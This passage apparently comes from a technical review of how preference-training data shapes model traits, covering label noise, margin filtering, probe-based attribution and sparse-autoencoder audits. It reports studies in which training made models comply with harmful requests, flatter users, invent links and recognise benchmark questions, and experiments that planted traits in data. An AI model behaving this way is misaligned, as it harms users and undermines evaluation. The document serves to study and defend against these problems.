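Near ties are common. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), human annotators treated 30.9% of pairs as equal when they ranked the two responses and 40.8% when they rated each separately. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* notes that annotators who can't mark both responses as bad have to pick one more or less at random. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates errors that occur mostly in close calls, which it describes as more realistic than uniform noise.

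Margins are poor at distinguishing ties from errors. Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, then scored the result with a model trained on the original data. The tie weight identified the replacements with an AUC of 0.619, lower than the flip weight's 0.659. On MultiPref, where several people labeled each pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 when the labelers were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most chose a tie. These averages are in the right order and the differences are statistically clear, but they are too small to sort individual pairs.

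Hard pairs create the opposite risk, that a filter removes the most instructive data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with small implicit margins as the most valuable, and reports better results than training on other selections. Wang and colleagues found pairs with margins near zero almost useless. The two studies used different models and datasets, and a small margin may mark a hard but correct pair in one dataset and a nearly random label in another. Training on the low-margin pairs and testing on carefully checked labels would help show which kind a dataset contains. This test wouldn't identify a minority view, because every minority label counts as an error against a test set labeled by the majority. Identifying one requires a record of who labeled what, which would show whether an annotator's unusual labels follow a consistent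 pattern.

### When the biased labels are the majority

In the earlier example of eight length pairs, labelers chose the longer response in six, and the fitted length weight was 1.10. Those six pairs have a margin of +1.10, and the two in which the shorter response won have a margin of −1.10. Filtering out pairs with negative margins removes those two. The longer response wins in every remaining pair, so increasing the length weight always lowers the loss, and the weight keeps growing for as long as training continues. Relabeling the two pairs has the same effect.

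More elaborate signals flag the same pairs. Confident learning holds out each pair in turn. Without one of the two dissenting pairs, the length weight rises to 1.79, so that pair looks even more like an error. Over several epochs, the probability of each dissenting label falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and stays there, which puts both pairs in the hard-to-learn group. Ten reward models would also flag both pairs unanimously.

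The filter removes two errors if the longer responses were more complete and two labelers made mistakes. But if the longer responses were padded and only two labelers noticed, it removes the only correct labels. The margins are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them whether deleting the two pairs is a good idea.

A reward model that can also judge quality does better, but only up to a point. Suppose 200 pairs each contain a better and a worse response, and the better one is longer in 100 pairs and shorter in the other 100. The reward model has one weight for quality and one for length. Two sets of labels for these pairs have 70 errors each. The first set has 35 errors in each half, while the second has 10 where the better response is longer and 60 where it is shorter.

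| | Errors at random | Errors favoring length |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted quality weight | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Fitted length weight | 0 | 1.30 |
| Wrong labels with a negative margin | 70 | 10 |
| Correct labels with a negative margin | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong labels left after filtering | 0 | 60 |

With random errors, the filter works perfectly. With errors that favor length, 40 of the 50 pairs it removes are correct, and the longer response is the chosen one in all 150 that remain. Once the longer response is chosen in more than half of the pairs where it is worse, the filter removes correct labels before errors. If it had been chosen in 40 of those 100 pairs instead of 60, the errors would still have had negative margins. Real reward models can also favor length over quality. Before Wang, Donoway and Murfet edited it, the Gemma 2 model preferred the worse response in most benchmark pairs where that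 response was longer or more heavily formatted.

Margins can still catch an isolated, blatant case where a longer response was preferred over a better one. *RE-PO* (2025) describes an UltraFeedback prompt that asks for only a single category number. The chosen response gives the right number, then adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, while the rejected one adds only a short explanation. The model had very low confidence in that label.

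Random errors also shrink the margins, because they pull the model in conflicting directions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapping 16% of HH-RLHF labels halved one reward model's average margin, and swapping 33% halved another's, while accuracy changed much less. A consistent bias instead gives the model an extra pattern to fit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a mild shared bias that moves the chance of choosing one of two equally good responses from 50% to 53%. The fitted margin then shifts by 0.12, and the slight majority of labels that follow the bias look correct.

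*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to find the reverse, that random noise harms reward models and systematic noise doesn't, but the systematic noise it tested was a calibration error in graded ratings rather than a preference for a trait. Reward models trained with this noise, which the paper calls systematic shift noise, scored about as well as the baseline. With a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones, the RewardBench score was 0.804, and with half replaced it fell to 0.757. An overall accuracy score could also miss a trait.

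Luo and colleagues' theory makes the dependence on the majority explicit. They prove that their method recovers the right preferences even if a fixed share of the labels is reversed, randomly or not. But the proof requires the initial DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction, and a strong enough bias violates that condition. Cho and colleagues also warn that their margins may be misleading when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

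### Bringing in an outside judge

The way out is information that doesn't come from the suspect labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. One trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and removes the pairs with the lowest average margins. Another uses six publicly available reward models and removes a pair if more than half of them prefer the rejected response. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version and had a separate reward model score its answers:

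| Dataset | No cleaning | Margins from its own labels | Vote of outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

The outside vote did better on all four, even though Yeh and Li gave the first method an advantage by reporting its result at whichever removal rate from 10% to 40% worked best. The scoring model may favor some of the same qualities as the outside models, which would exaggerate the vote's lead. The comparison measured general quality, so it doesn't show whether either method reduces a particular trait.

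*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also found many pairs whose label an independent reward model contradicted, in most task categories of the open DPO datasets it examined. But these contradictions help find labels affected by length bias only if the outside model doesn't favor long responses itself, and many do. A small verified set, like the 50 pairs that Kong and colleagues used, could supply the missing information if it included enough pairs in which the shorter response is better, but they tested it only on random flips. Influence scores get this information from their query set, which may be why they found planted length flips so much better than the reward model's confidence did.

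## Can a model's activations trace a trait to its comparisons?

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. Each layer of OLMo 2 7B produces 4,096 per token. Texts that share a property, such as refusing a request, tend to shift the activations in a similar direction. Researchers call that direction a probe when they use it to detect the property. Probe-based data attribution, which Xiao and Aranguri developed at Goodfire, uses such directions instead of computing gradients. It represents a change in the model's behavior as one direction and each comparison as another, then ranks the comparisons by how closely the two directions align.

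### From a change in behavior to a ranking

The method starts with $K$ prompts that the model answers differently before and after DPO. For each prompt $p_k$, the SFT model reads its own response and the DPO model's response. Averaging its activations at one layer over the tokens of a response gives a vector $a(p_k,y)$. The behavior vector is the average difference:

$$b = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[a(p_k,y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - a(p_k,y_k^{\text{SFT}})\big].$$

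The same SFT model then reads both responses of every training comparison, which gives each comparison its own vector $d$ and score $s$:

$$d = a(x,y_c) - a(x,y_r), \qquad s = \cos(b,d) = \frac{b\cdot d}{\|b\|\,\|d\|}.$$

A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the model's new responses differ from its old ones. Subtracting removes much of what two responses to the same prompt share, including their topic. Averaging over many prompts dilutes what is specific to any one prompt. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels reverses $d$, which changes the score's sign but not its size.

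### Four pairs in two dimensions

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, one that rises when a response complies with a harmful request and one that rises with length. On one prompt, the DPO model's response averages (5, 4) and the SFT model's averages (1, 2), a difference of (4, 2). On another prompt, the averages are (4, 1) and (2, 1), a difference of (2, 0). The behavior vector is the average of the two differences, (3, 1). It mostly represents compliance, but it also includes some length because one of the DPO model's responses was longer than the SFT model's.

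| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Dot product with (3, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chosen response complies, rejected one refuses | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 6 | 0.95 |
| B: chosen response is very slightly more compliant | (1.2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| C: both are harmless, chosen one is longer | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.32 |
| D: chosen response refuses, rejected one complies | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (−2, 0) | −6 | −0.95 |

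Pairs A and B tie because cosine similarity ignores the size of the difference. A dot product would rate A ten times higher. Pair C gets a positive score only because the behavior vector partly reflects length. Chance matches like this are common in two dimensions but much rarer in 4,096, where two unrelated directions usually have a cosine near zero. Pair D works against the trait, so removing it would probably make the model more compliant.

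### Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri used the method to trace the harmful compliance that OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests, then sampled 100 responses to each request from both checkpoints, with and without the formatting instruction. They kept the 150 requests that got harmful responses only from the DPO model and only with the instruction.

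Before ranking any data, the researchers tested whether the behavior vector could produce the trait. They steered the SFT model by adding the vector to its activations as it wrote. They tried layers 16 to 26, found that 19 and 20 worked best, and used layer 20 from then on. Steering made the model comply with more harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly affected its answers to harmful requests without one. The vector therefore captures something that drives this particular trait, although steering can't show which comparisons taught it.

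For the 378,000 DPO pairs, the developers of OLMo 2 had a pool of 20 language models write the responses and GPT-4o grade them. They used the best-graded response as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest. In the five pairs with the highest scores, between 0.57 and 0.59, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five with the lowest scores, between −0.63 and −0.57, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied.

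Xiao and Aranguri then edited the dataset, reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and measured harmful responses to 120 requests from a public collection of real conversations.

| Edit | Fall in harmful responses | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Relabel the same 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal and a small drop in mathematics |
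| Drop all pairs involving four of the 20 generating models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

This is strong evidence that the flagged pairs, as a group, helped cause the trait. The 30,000 pairs make up only 8% of the data, and nobody planted them. The trait didn't disappear, though, so other pairs must also have contributed or taken over.

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. The study's main text reports that removing pairs did not hurt the model on this measure, but its appendix reports a slight increase both after removing pairs and after relabeling them. An increase would make sense if the behavior vector partly represents compliance in general. Pairs that reward answering harmless but edgy requests would then also score high, and removing them would make the model more cautious. One of the five lowest-scoring pairs is consistent with this explanation, since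 its chosen response refuses to write harmless sarcastic criticism.

Xiao and Aranguri take the larger effect of relabeling as a sign that the dataset contains systematically mislabeled pairs. Many of the top pairs do look mislabeled, since a refusal would have been the better response. But relabeling also trains the model to refuse, so it would reduce compliance more than removal does even if the original labels were right.

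### The gradient method and the LLM judge

The study compared the probe's ranking with two others. One came from its DPO version of LESS, and the other scored each pair by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two responses. When 30,000 pairs were removed or relabeled, the probe's ranking reduced the trait the most. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the smallest number tested, both alternatives worked better than the probe. The probe therefore seems better at finding a large group of contributing pairs than at picking out the few worst ones.

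Xiao and Aranguri's judge did no better with a second prompt that scored both toxicity and whether the response followed a formatting instruction. The trait involved both, but the first prompt scored only toxicity, which could have explained the judge's weakness.

Scoring the full dataset took about 12 H100-hours with the probe, or roughly \$30, and 128 hours with LESS, or \$320. The judge cost \$500 in API fees. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. Finding requests that elicit the trait meant sampling 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests from two checkpoints, with and without the instruction. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses, more than four times as many as the judge scored to rank the whole dataset. Someone who already has prompts that elicit the trait can skip this search. LESS relied on the same 150 requests, so the probe is still cheaper than LESS, but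 it may not be cheaper than the judge, at least for tracing a single trait.

The results could also depend on the test requests' similarity to those used to build the probe, since both sets combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri found similar trends with more varied instructions, but they checked this on only 10 requests.

### Dropping whole generating models

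The largest reduction came from using the scores to find bad generating models rather than individual bad pairs. For each of the 20 generating models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares.

They did this with four rankings, each of which led to a different set of four models. The set that reduced the trait by 84% came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 difference vectors separately, instead of averaging them, and keeps the highest cosine. A pair can therefore score high by closely matching a single instance of the trait.

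The 84% is therefore the best of four attempts, and it required removing far more data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of the dataset, or 139,000 pairs. Most of those pairs presumably had nothing to do with harmful requests. But a source-level edit doesn't depend on scoring each pair correctly, and it can also remove pairs that help cause the trait without resembling it.

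### Looking for traits nobody has named

A similar calculation can be done without choosing a trait first. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real conversations, computed a behavior vector for each, and compared these with the vectors of randomly drawn training pairs. They then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of cosines. Some groups reflected changes in formatting or wordier greetings. Two groups contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but answered afterward.

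In one of those two groups, the chosen responses complied and the rejected ones refused, as expected. In the other, the chosen responses refused, so the pairs should have taught the opposite of what the model learned. Some of the prompts in these groups had no formatting instruction. The authors don't claim that grouping alone would have uncovered the specific trait they traced.

### Concept Influence

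The probe score looks like a heuristic, but Kowal and colleagues showed how scores of this kind relate to influence functions. Their own method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula but replaces the loss on a query example with $v\cdot a(x_q)$, the extent to which the activations on a query $x_q$ point along a concept direction $v$:

$$\mathcal I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(x_q)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z).$$

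The direction $v$ can be a probe for a trait such as sycophancy. This is meant to keep incidental wording in the query from determining the ranking. In one test, the query was a question about revenge and the model's violent answer, which also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave the most to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

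To get from here to a simple probe score, write $J_q$ and $J_z$ for the matrices that describe how the activations on the query and on the training example respond to small changes in the weights. The chain rule turns the formula into

$$\mathcal I_v(z) = -v^\top J_q\,H^{-1}J_z^\top\,\nabla_a\ell(z),$$

where $\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Kowal and colleagues replace $H$ with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does. They then replace $J_qJ_z^\top$ with the identity as well, which leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$.

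The negative gradient is the change in activations that would lower the loss fastest. As a stand-in for it, they use the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and on the response $y'$ that the model currently gives:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

This score, the projection difference, comes from earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. It needs no gradients, but the model has to write its own response to every training prompt. Leaving out $a(x,y')$ removes that requirement and gives the vector filter, $v\cdot a(x,y)$. The last substitution is the least rigorous step in the argument, because moving toward another response's activations may not be the fastest way to lower the loss.

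Using a comparison's rejected response as $y'$ makes the score $v\cdot d$, which is Xiao and Aranguri's score without the division by the vectors' lengths.

### How well the approximations did

Kowal and colleagues tested all of this on SFT data, which contains no comparisons. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. Training on such narrow data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated topics. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had a judge model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained model was.

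Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, but it was slower than the other scores. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142, and Concept Influence 1,170, excluding the time to estimate the Hessian. The two faster scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On wrong arithmetic, which looks nothing like an "evil" answer, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the bad examples at all. This matters for tracing unintended traits because the comparisons that cause them may look just as unrelated.

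A small subset could also have a larger effect than the whole dataset. Kowal and colleagues reported that training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on only the most influential examples gave about 10%.

They also fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same conversational score of 67. The fast score did best here, but the harmful trait was so weak to begin with that this was a much easier problem than the one in OLMo 2.

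### Representation gradients

Representation gradient tracing keeps the gradient with respect to the activations instead of replacing it with a difference. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues build a signature for each example from two parts. The first is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The second is the loss gradient with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which indicates how those activations would have to change to produce that response. The score is the cosine similarity between a training example's signature and that of a bad output.

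They mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models. Of the method's 100 top-ranked examples, 98–100% were harmful, compared with 43–56% for LESS, the best of the gradient methods. On a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the method took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours. But harmful requests are easy to distinguish from ordinary instructions. The main experiments also checked only whether the scores recovered planted examples, not whether removing flagged data changed the model.

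The method would also need to change to work on comparisons. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so swapping which one is preferred doesn't change the prompt half of the pair's signature. A pair that rewards refusing a harmful request could therefore score fairly high as a cause of the model complying with such requests.

### What similar activations leave out

The probe score omits several quantities that contribute to a comparison's causal effect. The product $J_qJ_z^\top$ describes how much of what the model learns on one prompt carries over to another. Two pairs with identical activation differences can still affect the query prompts differently if training on them changes different weights. The inverse Hessian lowers a pair's score when many other pairs constrain the same weights, so a score without it doesn't account for redundancy among pairs. The probe score also lacks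 the factor $\sigma(-m)$ from the DPO gradient, and activations from the SFT model can't show which pairs will lose their influence early in training.

Restricting the calculation to layer 20 also leaves out changes to later layers, which can't affect the activations at layer 20 but can affect what the model writes.

Most importantly, the probe finds pairs in which one response shows more of the trait than the other. A clean probe for sycophancy would give the router comparison, in which the better answer was also longer, a score near zero, however much that comparison actually affected the model's sycophancy. This may be why the same method had only weak effects on sycophancy in OLMo 3, where Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of it.

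Even when every example displays a trait, the most blatant ones may not contribute most to it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions misaligned. Removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores lowered this to about 40%. Removing the fifth that a harmfulness classifier rated worst, or a random fifth, made no significant difference. Each figure is an average over 12 training runs. In a half-and-half mix of good and bad advice, the classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for influence scores, yet filtering by influence worked at least as well. The classifier reads text, not activations, but filtering with it relies on the same assumption as activation-based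 methods, that the examples most like the trait are the ones that cause it.

How much this matters seems to vary by trait. Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested a variant of the activation method on SFT data. A model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the data lowered this rate to 13.9% when the half was chosen at random, to 6.1% when it was the half with the highest activation scores, and to zero when it was chosen by an LLM judge's ranking.

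They then tested seven traits that appeared when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a 25,000-example sample of its real SFT data, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of them, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples worked no better than removing random ones, whichever method ranked them. Refusal was the exception. It didn't increase when they trained only on coding or reasoning problems, but it returned when they added the flagged examples to the coding data. The top pairs in Xiao and Aranguri's ranking also involved refusal, which they discouraged, so the success in OLMo 2 may be due as much to the choice of trait as to the method.

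## Can traits be predicted from the comparisons before training?

The probe in the previous section starts from a trait that a trained model already shows. Before preference training, an auditor has only the comparisons and the SFT checkpoint. The auditor can still predict traits from the comparisons, because DPO makes a model write more like the chosen responses and less like the rejected ones. If the chosen responses contain more bold text than the rejected ones, the trained model will probably use more of it too. But two responses can differ in thousands of ways, so the auditor needs a way to choose which differences to measure.

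### Letting the data suggest the traits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reproduce a vector, such as a model's activations on one token, as a sum of a few features from a much longer list. Many features each respond to one recognizable kind of text, such as refusals or tables. A language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description of the feature.

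In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this to seven preference datasets. They turned each response into an embedding, a vector that summarizes its content, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. They trained an SAE with 32 features on these differences, with about four features active for any one pair. They then estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

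In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting raises it by 19. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting preferences about refusal.

Part of the audit doesn't need labels. If paired responses never differ in some property, the labels can't record a preference about it. Responses in the PRISM dataset, which come from 21 models, differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the topic. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the responses under instructions to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

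The features miss part of what drives the labels. They predict which response won with an average AUC of 0.672, while a fine-tuned reward model reaches 0.766, so about a third of the predictable signal lies outside them. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found a similar trade-off between describing features and predicting labels when the labels came from language models, as they do in many DPO datasets. Their SAE produced 18 features with reliable descriptions out of 32, compared with 4 for principal component analysis, an older technique. Methods trained to predict the labels had much higher AUCs, 0.81–0.84 against 0.61–0.66 for the SAE, but produced at most 6 describable features. A trait could easily come from the part of the signal that the describable features don't capture.

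Movva and colleagues also relabeled harmful examples in LMArena that they had found using the anti-refusal feature. The safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. That benchmark tests reward models, so the gain doesn't show how a finished assistant would behave.

### From features to predictions

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such features predict what DPO will teach. They mainly used Dolci, the roughly 260,000 comparisons from OLMo 3's preference stage, and a Llama-3.1-8B model they had trained with SFT. Their SAE takes this model's activations as input instead of a separate embedding. It has about 65,000 features and captures 83% of the variance in activations on Dolci.

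For the dataset-wide view, they first sorted the features into 814 clusters that tend to fire on the same texts. Write $c_{i,g}$ for the share of tokens in pair $i$'s chosen response on which feature $g$ fires, and $r_{i,g}$ for the same share in the rejected response. For a feature cluster $R_m$, the pair's score is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>0.01]\Big).$$

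A feature counts as +1 if it passes the 1% threshold only in the chosen response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.

They then grouped the pairs into 512 data clusters with a median of 401 pairs each. The grouping uses the sum of a feature's activity in both responses and ignores which response won. Two pairs about graphic content go in the same cluster even if a refusal won in one and lost in the other. Grouping by the score $u$ would have made the next step circular, because the clusters would lean toward one side by construction.

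The last step compares the average score inside a data cluster $B_k$ with the average everywhere else:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i\in B_k}(u_{i,m}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B_k}(u_{i,m}).$$

Suppose heading features average +0.20 across a dataset because chosen responses are generally more elaborate, and a cluster of recipe questions also averages +0.20. If we tested each cluster against zero, the recipes would look like a source of heavy formatting, and so would nearly every other cluster. Comparing each cluster with the rest of the data instead would give the recipes a difference of zero, while a cluster of medical questions that averages +0.50 would stand out with a difference of +0.30.

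This comparison misses traits that are spread evenly across the dataset. If chosen responses use more headings than rejected ones by the same amount in every cluster, each cluster's difference is zero, but DPO will still teach the model to use headings. Such a trait appears only in the raw average over the whole dataset.

The 814 feature clusters and 512 data clusters form more than 400,000 combinations, and some will show large differences by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore computed each difference separately on two halves of the data and kept it only if the signs agreed. They then ranked the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two differences. This ranking matters more than the sign check, which a combination with no real effect would pass about half the time.

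The second view is conditioned on prompts. It clusters the features that fire on prompts, selects the pairs that express a given cluster most strongly, and compares the differences between their chosen and rejected responses with the differences in other pairs. A dataset-wide count might show that chosen responses refuse more often. The prompt view can also show whether they refuse dangerous requests or harmless requests for advice.

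### How well the predictions held up

To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO, sampled its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The $R^2$ between predicted and observed changes was 0.9 for the dataset-wide view and 0.58 for the prompt view. The researchers expected the prompt view to do worse because many of its clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

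An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was easy because the prompts came from the training data, and DPO had just pushed the model toward the chosen responses to those prompts. The $R^2$ also measures agreement across feature clusters, not how accurately the method forecasts any particular trait. It doesn't show that removing the responsible pairs would prevent the change.

Goodfire's announcement of this research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports the 0.9 but not the 0.58. The company is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells. Goodfire argues that having a language model read the dataset gives only a guess about what training will teach, while features measure it directly, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

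The forecasts did lead to traits that few people would have thought to test for. The dataset-wide view turned up pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, often ones framed as fiction, and safety benchmarks confirmed that DPO had weakened the model's safeguards. The prompt view turned up four narrower traits:

- inventing links when asked for resources on sensitive topics
- praising users who ask speculative or nonsensical physics questions
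- writing a peculiar genre of fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish
- recognizing which benchmark a question comes from

All four traits increased after DPO. The physics result shows why a forecast can be more useful than a standard evaluation. On 15 general sycophancy tests, the SFT model already scored high and DPO changed little, so those tests would have missed the increase in the physics trait. In one physics preference pair, a user complains that no explanation of photons makes sense. The chosen response calls this concern "profoundly valid" before explaining, while the rejected one goes straight to a definition. The test for this trait measured praise of the question, so it covers flattery better than agreement with mistakes.

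### Five ways to stop a trait from being learned

Once they had a suspect trait, Bhalla and colleagues tried to keep DPO from teaching it. Removing examples drops whole pairs, and removing tokens drops only the words that express the trait. Reward shaping keeps all the text and adds an offset to the margin:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda\,(s_c-s_r)\big),$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected responses show the trait. The offset changes how hard each pair pulls on the model, just as a larger or smaller margin would. A pair pulls less if its chosen response shows more of the trait, and more if its rejected response does. Reward shaping is thus a softer form of removal for some pairs and extra emphasis for others.

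Steering adds the trait's direction to the activations during training. This already pushes the model toward the trait, so training needs to change the weights less to produce it. Inoculation prompting provides the same push through an added instruction, such as "Use bold formatting heavily." Both additions are removed after training.

The researchers first tested these remedies on planted traits: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict. For each trait, they replaced about 5% of the Dolci pairs with new ones whose chosen response showed the trait, and rewrote a similar share of the SFT responses. In the goblin experiment, the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the planted traits substantially. Removing tokens worked less well, except on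 the goblin trait, which depends on specific words. The researchers didn't test removing examples, because dropping every planted pair would have restored ordinary training. They also built each trait's direction from separate examples of that trait, so the experiment tests the remedies but not the search for unknown traits.

Formatting was a more realistic test because models learn it from Dolci without any tampering, and a text search can measure it exactly. The researchers targeted bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules, and tables, one at a time. Reward shaping and token removal were best at returning formatting to its SFT level while mostly preserving accuracy on other tasks. But an edit aimed at bold text often reduced tables and emoji as well, apparently because some of the detectors responded to elaborate style in general. SAE features were more selective but reduced formatting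 less overall, perhaps because one feature covers bold text only in certain contexts.

### Restoring the safeguards

For the weakened safeguards, the researchers switched from SAE clusters to a single refusal direction in the activations, similar to the probe in the previous section. They ranked individual pairs by how much more the rejected response refused than the chosen one, then removed the top 5%. They used the same scores for reward shaping. Each cell below gives the rate of harmful responses, followed in parentheses by the share of harmless requests the model answered.

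| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (89%) | 21.7% (99%) | 15.6% (96%) | 4.0% (84%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% (90%) | 13.2% (98%) | 5.8% (93%) | 1.4% (80%) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% (90%) | 14.3% (100%) | 5.1% (98%) | 3.4% (96%) |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% (88%) | 19.7% (98%) | 5.0% (94%) | 0.3% (86%) |

The Tulu model trained on a different set of 337,000 comparisons, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci. Removing the pairs brought harmful responses down to the SFT level or below in all four models, and accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed within about a point of ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that those pairs helped weaken the safeguards, although the study has no run with the same number of pairs removed at random. For the two smaller models, the table also shows the best of several settings.

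Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which reduced harmful responses the most. But it does so by teaching refusal more strongly than the original data did, and three of the four models refused more harmless requests than they had after SFT. Removal seems better for someone who only wants to undo what DPO taught.

Steering was less dependable. When the researchers steered toward refusal on the chosen responses, training seemed to compensate for it, and the refusal direction had less effect on the finished model. Steering on the rejected responses worked better, with 8.8% harmful responses in the 70B model compared with 17.9%. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from this experiment.

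### Narrow traits were harder to remove

The four narrow traits mostly persisted after the edits. The table shows the best result for each kind of edit, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 prompts per trait.

| Trait | SFT | DPO | Pairs removed | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise for physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | 1.80 |
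| Fan fiction (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | not reported |
| Naming the source benchmark | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it undid 15% of the increase. It required removing all 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a link. The count of invented links includes any address that didn't respond to an automated request, so a few may have been real. Reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in praise for physics questions, but with 100 prompts that could be due to chance.

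The researchers suspect that these traits are too rare in the data, or too entangled with other traits, to isolate. In support, they show that reward shaping can greatly increase a model's playfulness, a trait they could adjust across the whole dataset. This shows that the technique works when it has many pairs to act on, but not which other pairs led the model to invent links.

### A cluster instead of a pair

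A single pair's score is mostly noise, so it helps to trace a trait to a cluster of pairs instead. Averaging over 400 pairs shrinks random variation about 20-fold. People can also read a few dozen examples from a cluster and recognize a pattern that nobody had named. For example, a reader would probably dismiss one fan fiction pair, but a group of them suggests a problem with where the prompts came from. The developers could then fix the source or rewrite the responses.

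Removing a whole cluster doesn't show how each comparison in it affects the trait, because the cluster contains pairs that reward the trait, pairs that do nothing and perhaps some that discourage it. The result is also ambiguous in the same way as a single label. If a cluster's chosen responses are both warmer and more accurate, the test can't show which difference the model will carry over to new prompts.

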